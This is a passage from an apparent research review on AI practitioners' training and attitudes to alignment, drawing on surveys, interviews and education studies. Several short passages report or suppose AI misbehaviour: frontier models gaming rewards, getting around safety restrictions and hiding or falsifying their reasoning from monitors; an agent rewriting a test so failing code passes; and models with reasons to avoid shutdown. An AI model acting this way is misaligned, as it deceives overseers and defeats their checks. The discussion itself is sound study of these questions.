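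Participants liked the structure of both methods. Many already knew something like FMEA, while STPA was less familiar. One researcher said that people prefer to think of one thing causing the next and find it hard to consider all the connections at once. Others wondered how to analyse a large language model that people could use for almost anything. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to change their staff and incentives.

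The participants had no expertise in safety engineering, a gap in their education that a course could fill. But they also said that product teams got credit for launches and research teams for papers. One researcher expected a product team to say that a safety measure was nice but had nothing to do with how the company judged their performance. Rismani and colleagues note that regulation and company structures also changed when makers of cars and medical devices adopted these methods, which makes it doubtful that training alone would be enough.

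These were first impressions from participants who heard about each method for around five minutes, discussed it for about ten, and ran out of time for the last step of STPA. Only two of the 30 participants were engineers. Rismani and colleagues cite an earlier set of eight interviews, from which Martelaro and coauthors concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. Neither study had teams try the methods on a real product and count what they found.

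### Staff who fear their own models

None of these researchers set out to study what engineers at the leading AI companies think about alignment, and confidentiality agreements make interviews with them hard to arrange. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news report, draws on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released.

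The sources worried about alignment as well as misuse. The companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and the sources said more capable models get better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have tried to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write before they act. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it.

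The insiders who noticed alignment failures are a clear counterexample to the claim that people who spend their days raising scores can't see them. Some of these insiders presumably took the same courses and used the same benchmarks as everyone else. They disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

The report can't show how common these views are, because alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. It also doesn't explain how the people interviewed came to notice the failures. Some may have joined because they were already worried about AI, and others may have changed their minds after watching a model deceive someone. An engineer who uses a finished model to sort messages at an ordinary company doesn't have the same colleagues or see the same evidence.

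Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, much as the ethics workers in Ali's study complained about launch dates. The companies deny ignoring the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

### Learning by reviewing AI's code

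One of Madaio's interviewees said that software engineers get better by learning from people who have been in the industry for decades. Engineers who learn this way pick up habits that no guide mentions, such as which warnings to ignore and when to read the data. They can also pick up blind spots. Madaio and colleagues warn that people who learn only from mentors with similar values may repeat whatever the field already does.

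Many engineers now write less code and spend more time directing AI agents and reviewing the agents' work. This could weaken apprenticeship. If agents do the small jobs that beginners used to do, senior colleagues have fewer chances to correct beginners, and beginners may find it harder to judge kinds of code they have never written.

But reviewing an agent's work could also teach a junior engineer at the clinic about alignment. Suppose she asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test, and the agent rewrites the test so that the program passes. She will approve the change if she checks only that the tests pass, but if she reads it, she will see specification gaming in her own work, which is probably more memorable than a lecture about a cleaning robot. Whether she reads it will depend partly on her employer, because a company that counts how many changes she approves each day gives her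 little reason to read them.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning new engineers to write most of their own code for six months or to supervise an agent that writes it. Everyone would then review the same set of changes, including a few that pass their tests by cheating. Comparing how many of those each group caught would show whether supervising agents makes people better at noticing this kind of failure, or just more used to approving the agents' work.

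## What AI researchers say worries them

Fieldwork and interviews cover a few dozen people at a time. Surveys can reach thousands, so they are better for measuring how common a worry is, although each person spends only a few minutes answering. Most of these surveys went to people who had published research, so they are less informative about engineers who only build products. But several included direct questions about alignment, which are rare in studies of classrooms and companies.

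Two of the surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, researchers were asked for their greatest worry about AI, and 4% mentioned alignment or control while 3% mentioned existential risk, meaning an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. In the other, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### One greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those named on 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. 3,718 people wrote a reply to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

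The team tried sorting the replies with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand. Each reply could be placed under up to three headings.

| Greatest worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Performance, such as wrong answers | 4.0% |
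| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 149 people mentioned alignment and control, and 126 mentioned existential risk. These counts depend partly on how the coders divided replies into headings. A single heading for alignment and existential risk would have covered between 4.0% and 7.4% of replies, depending on how many people mentioned both. At 7.4% it would rank fourth, just above jobs. But anyone who merges those two should also merge the headings about people using AI badly, and nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of these people described a specific case, so it was often unclear whether they meant accidents or crimes.

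Performance got the same share as alignment in this table, and most of the leading worries are social harms. That counts against the simplest version of the idea that training narrows attention. If researchers had learned to see failure as a low score, one might expect performance to be near the top. But the question was about AI in general, not a model the person was building, so someone who worries about fake news could still check only accuracy at work.

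Many of the researchers also attributed the danger to users. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that this treats the technology and its makers as neutral. Widder and Nafus's interviewees similarly placed responsibility outside their own teams. Yet two-thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' study agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects.

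O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public. From a list of possible harms, AI researchers and the public both most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Technical education had therefore not given these researchers unusual social worries, at least when they chose from a supplied list. However, only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

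### Agreeing without knowing the term

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from alignment research and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

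One of the alignment ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals. Suppose one of the clinic's agents answers messages and another books appointments. Neither can do its job if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable version of either would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it that goal. More money or computing power would also help with both jobs.

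Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which doesn't match the detailed results.) With 111 people, the usual 95% margin of error on 21% is

1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 111) ≈ 0.076

or about 7.6 percentage points, so the range is roughly 13% to 29%. This would be right if Field had picked people at random from the whole field, and it doesn't allow for any difference between those who answered and those who didn't.

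| Idea | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

The last row suggests that experts can know an idea without knowing its name. Empirical risk minimisation is the textbook name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. The student with the clinic's messages does this in her first project, and practitioners constantly do some version of it, but 43% of Field's experts had at most heard of the term. They may know instrumental convergence in the same way. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. At least 30% of the sample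 must therefore have accepted something like the idea without knowing the term well.

### Naming a worry and accepting it

The 4% and the 78% can both be right because they answer different questions. Suppose 100 researchers all rate their worry about misinformation at eight out of ten and their worry about misaligned AI at seven. None of them would name misaligned AI as their greatest worry, but all of them might say it deserves concern.

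It is also easy to agree that other people should be concerned. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with that statement and also thought technical researchers should be concerned. Those views are consistent, but holding them is very different from wanting to work on the problem.

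*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023. Some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may do literally what people request instead of what they hoped for, which is the worry behind specification gaming. Of those who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

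Few researchers raise alignment themselves, but most call it a serious problem once someone points it out. This looks a little like what one would expect if training had taught them to overlook it. The comparison is weak, though, because different people answered the two surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues also allowed only one greatest worry, so someone who left out alignment may have ranked it second. The answer about the value of working on alignment now fits reasoned disagreement better, since people can accept that a problem is real but think it can wait.

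Specialists in AI risk also spread their choices widely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 of them for a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The study ran from September to November 2025. Only 26.8% put the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three concerns from a list of 24. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5% (3/24).

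Yet on average the specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. Their average for AI misalignment was about 17%, or 9% with practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. The specialists rated only risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

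### A 5% chance of extinction

For the AI Impacts survey's best-known result, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Three other wordings, about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, produced medians of 5% or 10%.

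Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to a survey by AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and he noted that not every researcher accepts that the machines they describe will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about existential risk.

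Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that whether most researchers consider the risk real is worth knowing, and that at least one survey should include the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction. She thinks there was little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work was easy to find.

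These are good answers to the charge that the sample was full of people who already feared AI, but they don't fully answer Dietterich's objection to the questions themselves. The survey's own results are evidence that wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same odds that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, although that sounds like nearly the same thing.

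Grace and colleagues cite another study that found an even larger effect. College graduates estimated existential risk from AI as almost a million times lower after reading examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

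The 5% figure is therefore poor evidence of how likely extinction is, and Grace and colleagues say experts' predictions are unreliable. It is better evidence that most published researchers, when asked, don't rule out extinction. Some of them may have had a different disaster in mind, though. AI Impacts notes that several wrote in other outcomes, and that the questions don't distinguish extinction from a severe loss of human power.

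### Who answers

In both large surveys, most of the people invited didn't answer. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment and heard from 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 people in their analysis are 4.3% of those they invited. Field estimates a response rate of about 10%.

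A large sample does not correct for this. The ordinary margin of error on O'Donovan's 3.4% for existential risk is only about 0.6 percentage points. But if 10% of the authors emailed worried most about existential risk, and only 1.5% of those people replied, compared with 4.6% of everyone else, the survey result would be 3.5%. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and we can't tell from the survey which way any bias runs. Worried people may well have been keener to reply, in which case the true share is below 3.4%.

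AI Impacts tested for one form of selection bias. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, then looked only at those who said "a little" or "very little". Their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey because of its subject, so committed activists probably didn't produce the overall figure.

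Survey results also depend on who is invited. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Its respondents may therefore worry less about social harm than AI researchers as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example of how differently groups can respond to identical wording. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

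### Does ignorance explain the lack of concern?

Field found that the people least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from alignment research, and suggests that their scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. That explanation is doubtful, and so is the further step of blaming their training, which rarely covers those ideas.

The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was fairly weak, at −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to −0.05.

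A handful of people could also have produced it. About 9% of the respondents, or ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Now suppose that all ten safety researchers were among the 23 or so people who knew the term, and that knowing it made no difference to anyone else, so that everyone else averaged 3.3. The people who knew the term would average

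(10 × 1.57 + 13 × 3.3) / 23 ≈ 2.55

compared with 3.3 for those who didn't. Given how widely Field's respondents varied, that gap would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.25. So the result is what one might see if familiarity had no connection with concern among ordinary researchers. Field could check this by leaving out the safety researchers and calculating the correlation again.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether the reading or the unease came first. Engineers who are already uneasy about AI have a reason to read about alignment and will pick up its vocabulary, while those who think the subject is science fiction will not, so the survey would show the same pattern even if the reading had changed nobody's mind.

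Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One was Russell's summary of the alignment problem, two were other warnings about technology, and the last was a news article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. This is some evidence against the idea that a little reading creates concern. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage. A semester's course could have a much larger effect, and groups of 22 are too small to reveal a small one.

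The AI Impacts data show a similar pattern. Researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave somewhat higher probabilities of disaster than the rest, but the median among those who had hardly thought about it was still 5%. People seem able to consider a catastrophe possible without the alignment literature, though they may need it to say what would cause one, which neither survey tested.

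Even if unfamiliarity does reduce concern, that wouldn't mean the training was poor. Instrumental convergence began as an argument about very advanced agents, so a lecturer could reasonably have left it out of a 2015 course on image recognition. Field's respondents were much more familiar with the alignment problem in general, which 47% knew well or fairly well.

### Researchers who know the arguments and reject them

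O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results quite differently from Field. They think AI researchers mostly regard AI as "normal technology", a phrase from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did, but only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, and they can keep control of it with familiar tools such as testing and regulation. The harms to prepare for would then come from how people use it.

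Some respondents had clearly met the opposing argument. One, writing to O'Donovan and colleagues, was worried not about a superintelligent machine going rogue but about people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit. Another told Field that language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". A third objected to predictions that simply extend a trend line, because the same reasoning applied to Moore's law would eventually give transistors smaller than the shortest meaningful length in physics. Since these respondents had reasons for their views, more reading about alignment might not have changed their minds.

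Other surveys suggest that such doubts are common. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an AAAI survey of 475 members, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry about alignment or existential risk (5% versus 1%) and less likely to worry about hype (2% versus 10%).

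Knowing the theory doesn't always lead people to agree with it. Among Field's respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% still thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The 29% is only about seven people, but unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain their view.

Doubting AGI does not resolve the alignment problem. The clinic's agent doesn't need superhuman intelligence to relabel urgent messages. A researcher may be right to dismiss robot takeovers and still have no view about an agent that games its target next month. Surveys that ask mainly about extinction could make alignment look like a question about the distant future.

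Some of the objections are also dated. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their questions in mid-2024, and AI Impacts asked in October 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. The claim that language models have no objectives was easier to make then than after Anthropic's October 2026 report. Someone who sees AI as normal technology can reply that Anthropic fixed the problem in the normal way, by cutting off the internet connection. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that such systems need supervision because of what they pursue, not only because of who uses them.

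Surveys since then have asked narrower groups or different questions. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel from April and May 2026, but its published timelines are about AI capabilities. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while forecasters with strong records expected it by 2028. To find out whether agents have changed what ordinary researchers worry about, someone would need to ask a similar sample O'Donovan's question now.

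Many researchers also have both hopes and fears about AI, so their greatest worry alone doesn't represent their views. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. A scientist in the largest group might sincerely tell one survey that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and another that extinction is a real possibility.

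### Employers, seniority and education

To learn whether training affects these opinions, we would want to compare researchers with different training. The surveys mostly compare them in other ways.

The results on employers depend on which employers the survey includes. Karanam reports that about 3% of respondents named existential risk in both universities and industry. AI Impacts likewise found medians of at least 5% in both. But "industry" covers everyone from a bank's data scientists to the staff of OpenAI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) separates the leading AI companies from the rest. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews were about AI that improves AI, a subject related to alignment but distinct from it.

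Everyone who worked at a leading company at the time said that colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios and that their superiors encouraged these conversations. Academics were more sceptical, and several had given the subject little thought. One said that raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where failing to criticise an idea suggests that you don't know enough.

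These researchers presumably had fairly similar technical educations, so training is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The interviewees suggested instead that people inside the companies had watched models improve quickly and had seen earlier objections fail, and that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers on intelligence explosions, so the contrast may be sharper in this group than in the field as a whole.

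Seniority made little difference to how likely respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought extremely bad outcomes were. If years in the profession steadily narrowed people's attention, senior researchers should have given lower estimates. But even the most junior respondents had already published at a leading venue, so they had completed most of their training.

Gender made a clearer difference to worry about bias, which 8% of women and 4% of men named in O'Donovan's survey. Men and women in the same field have usually taken similar courses, so this difference probably comes from experience outside coursework.

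Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, come closer to comparing researchers by training. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and divided them into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative fields. Technical researchers tended to place less value on research with human subjects and worked less often with other disciplines. This agrees with the finding that few safety papers study people, although it concerns methods rather than worries. However, several of the technical researchers they interviewed criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single number.

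There is very little evidence on education itself. O'Donovan and colleagues recorded that 71% of their respondents had doctorates but reported no comparison by degree. AI Impacts compared people by where they took their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people sooner than those who had studied in North America did, and their median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment were higher than those of respondents overall. Differences in university teaching may explain this, but so may growing up in different countries and reading different news. None of the published results compares researchers by the courses they took or by what worried them before they started.

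## Whether changing the training changes what people notice

A few studies follow students through a degree, and others test the effect of changing part of the training. Most are about ethics or a sense of duty to the public, so they are only indirectly relevant to alignment.

### Four years of engineering school

In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 engineering students at four US colleges. They were studying engineering in general, not machine learning, and just over half attended MIT. Cech asked the students how important three things are to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, "social consciousness", averaged how much students personally cared about improving society, being active in their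 community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

Cech surveyed engineering students as freshmen, again in their third or fourth year, and, if they went into engineering jobs, 18 months after graduation. All four of her measures of their concern for public welfare fell, she says in *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), an interview with the National Society of Professional Engineers. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024), a later attempt to repeat her work, gives her averages for social consciousness as 2.94 in the first year and 2.74 in the last, on a four-point scale. The average would fall that much if one student in five lowered every answer by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

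*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier paper with 245 students, reports the career questions separately. By the third year, the importance of understanding how people use machines had fallen from 4.28 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, while the importance of professional and ethical responsibilities had fallen only from 4.31 to 4.19. If these students' attention was narrowing, they were losing interest in users much faster than in ethics.

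Cech blames the engineering programmes. Students who thought in their first year that their programme stressed ethics, policy and a broad education tended to lose less of their social consciousness. She calls this relationship causal, but the data don't establish that. A student who already cares about ethics may notice more of it in her courses, and the statistical model explained only about 6% of the variation in how much students changed. The study also didn't compare engineering students with students of other subjects, such as history, who may also become less idealistic between 18 and 22.

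*Disengaging or Disappearing* raises one rival explanation, that engineering may lose its most socially motivated students. That would lower the average even if nobody changed their mind. But departures can't explain the result in Cech's 2010 paper, because she compared the same people over time and included only those who stayed in engineering.

### Attempts to find the decline again

Between 2015 and 2019, Howland and colleagues asked 278 students at four other US universities nearly the same four questions about social consciousness in their first and final years. The average went from 2.97 to 2.95, which could easily be chance. The changes in the two studies differ by 0.18 points, more than twice the standard error even on a cautious calculation, so chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies covered different colleges and different years, and Howland and colleagues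 point out that theirs ran through the 2016 presidential election and a period of intense public argument about race.

Other answers count against the idea that engineering school narrows people's attention. By the end, more students rejected the statement that risky uses of new technologies are "completely the responsibility of people who use them". Many of the practitioners Widder and Nafus interviewed held something close to the view these students rejected. But in all three surveys, the students rated social considerations the least important of seven aspects of engineering work, and health and safety the most important. They had also volunteered for a survey about ethics, so they may have been more interested in the subject than their classmates.

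*Influences and inhibitors in STEM undergraduate social responsibility development* (Schiff, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 124 Georgia Tech students just before college in 2017 and again near graduation in 2021. About six in ten were studying engineering. Most of the students' attitudes barely changed, but their sense that professional skills bring a duty to help others fell from 5.65 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The students also divided ten stones among eight possible career priorities. Salary gained an average of 0.39 stones, while the number given to helping others didn't clearly change.

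Courses seem to have had little effect either way. Only 20% of the students came across questions of social responsibility in their major at least once a month, while 68% did so through their own reading and viewing. The students interviewed had generally become more aware of social problems but less confident that they could do anything about them, in some cases after a summer internship. One said, "I constantly have to make business cases for ethics", which sounds more like an effect of workplace incentives than of anything she learned in class.

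Computing students may start from a lower level. Kreth, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *Social responsibility attitudes among undergraduate computer science students*, surveyed 982 Georgia Tech students at or near graduation, 184 of them in computing. On the same sense of professional duty, the computing students averaged 4.84 out of seven, and the published averages imply about 5.38 for everyone else. This gap is more than twice the fall that Schiff and colleagues found over four years of college, so who chooses computing could matter more than what happens to them afterwards. Computing courses could also lower the score while other courses don't. A survey at graduation can't separate these explanations, and 70% of the computing majors were men, who had scored lower than women in earlier studies of engineers.

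None of these scales measures what people notice. A student may care less about society at 22 than she did at 18 and still be much better at finding a flaw in a triage system, because she now understands how such systems work.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

Giving engineers better rules would be an easy way to change how they behave. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional body in computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version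 with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, such as one about taking company code home on a personal hard drive, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two halves on any scenario, for students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had hardly looked at the code of ethics did not change this result.

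Because McNamara and colleagues assigned people at random, self-selection can't explain the result. But with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 19 percentage points on a single scenario. The comparison group had also just heard that ethics mattered to their employer, so the experiment tested the text of the code, not a general reminder to behave well. And because each scenario already identified the ethical problem, the experiment couldn't show whether a code helps people notice problems during ordinary work.

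One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised when inspectors were testing a car and reduced its pollution only then. Twelve of the 63 students and 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write software like this. They can't have overlooked the problem, because it was the subject of the question. This is worrying for anyone who hopes engineers will object to an AI model that behaves well only when it is being tested, although writing such software on request is different from discovering that a model has learned to do it by itself.

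Afterwards, the researchers invited participants to say whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that memorable news stories may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That is plausible, and it would be good news for alignment, which now has some memorable stories too. But the study did not randomise which students knew about the Volkswagen case, and those who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

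### Ethics taught inside technical courses

Most evaluations of ethics teaching have been encouraging. The University of Toronto adds short ethics modules to its computer science courses, and the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies in which Diane Horton and her colleagues evaluated them.

The first, from 2022, covered two modules in a second programming course. The topic was contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and students argued for an assigned party, such as health officials or people worried about their privacy. A writing exercise counted for 1% of the grade. The researchers measured interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them on a single scale with a maximum of 42, according to a reader's summary, *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*.

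| | Students | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| Took a different course without them | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

The students who took the modules gained about 3.9 points more than the comparison group. The two groups started with similar scores, so this is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But students weren't randomly assigned, and the comparison group had more women and more students whose parents hadn't been to college. The bigger limitation is that the scale measures how confident students are about spotting ethical issues, and a student can leave a class on contact tracing much more confident without being any better at it.

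Horton's group next asked whether students benefit from meeting such modules in several courses. They found that more modules are not necessarily better, and a modest number spread over a degree may be enough to keep students' interest and confidence up. In 2024 they reported on students who had gone on to work placements in industry or research. The results suggested that the modules could help students recognise and deal with ethical issues at work, although the researchers wanted more evidence. Of the Toronto studies, this one comes closest to what people do on the job, but it still relies partly on students' own accounts of what helped them.

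A study of a similar programme at Northeastern University, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), also reports positive results. It warns that the popularity of this kind of teaching has grown faster than the evidence that it works.

The evaluation most relevant to practitioners took place in a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) describes how ethics was included in the ordinary work of the course. Students predicted breast cancer survival and looked for bias between social groups. They used recordings of job interviews to predict who would seem hireable, and discussed what could happen if an employer used the model. In a team project, they detected depression from speech and tried to stop their system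 from leaking people's identities.

Students rated 28 statements about AI ethics at the start and end of the semester, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Ratings did not change significantly for any group of statements. Average support for considering ethics during design went from 2.49 to 2.38. It started so close to the maximum that the questionnaire could hardly have recorded an improvement. For the same reason, researchers learn little by asking practitioners whether ethics matters.

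The essays are more informative. Students read about three imaginary systems, including one that used X-rays from a single private hospital to estimate how badly COVID-19 had damaged patients' lungs, and wrote down any questions or concerns they had. The researchers counted how many of six broad themes, such as privacy or human oversight, each student raised, and graded the discussion of each theme from 0 (no mention) to 3 (complex analysis). They dropped a seventh theme, fairness, because graders agreed on its depth only about half the time.

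Average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60, a statistically significant but small gain, while the average number of themes barely changed, from 1.69 to 1.74. After a semester that mixed ethics into nearly every assignment, students had more to say about the problems they noticed but did not notice clearly more kinds of problem. The themes are broad, so a student who went from raising one privacy concern to three would still count as raising one theme. Still, this is one of the few studies to ask students an open question about a system and count what they pick out.

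Only 33 students answered both surveys. There was no comparison class, and a semester of graduate school could improve anyone's essays. The researchers also couldn't tell whether some students had used AI to write theirs.

### NeurIPS asks for broader impacts

Conferences can change what researchers write much faster than universities can change degrees. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible effects on society, good and bad. But the organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and researchers with theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

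This was something like a natural experiment, because many practitioners suddenly had to answer a question that they had not addressed in most of their papers. Only 1% of the highly cited earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues read had discussed possible harm. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements from the 2020 conference. Authors wrote about privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to prevent harm. They varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted.

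Researchers could evidently write something about social harm when asked to on a form, which is evidence against the idea that their training had left them unable to think of any. But a statement written just before a deadline doesn't show that its author thought about harm while choosing the project. The areas that Nanayakkara and colleagues highlight also mainly concern social harms, so an author could fill in the section on privacy without considering whether her agent might game its reward.

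NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement in 2021 with a checklist. One item asked whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. They could answer no and explain why, and because the answer couldn't affect whether a paper was accepted, it gave them little incentive to discuss those effects. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and drew lessons for later rules. They stressed that authors need good incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of what a statement should achieve.

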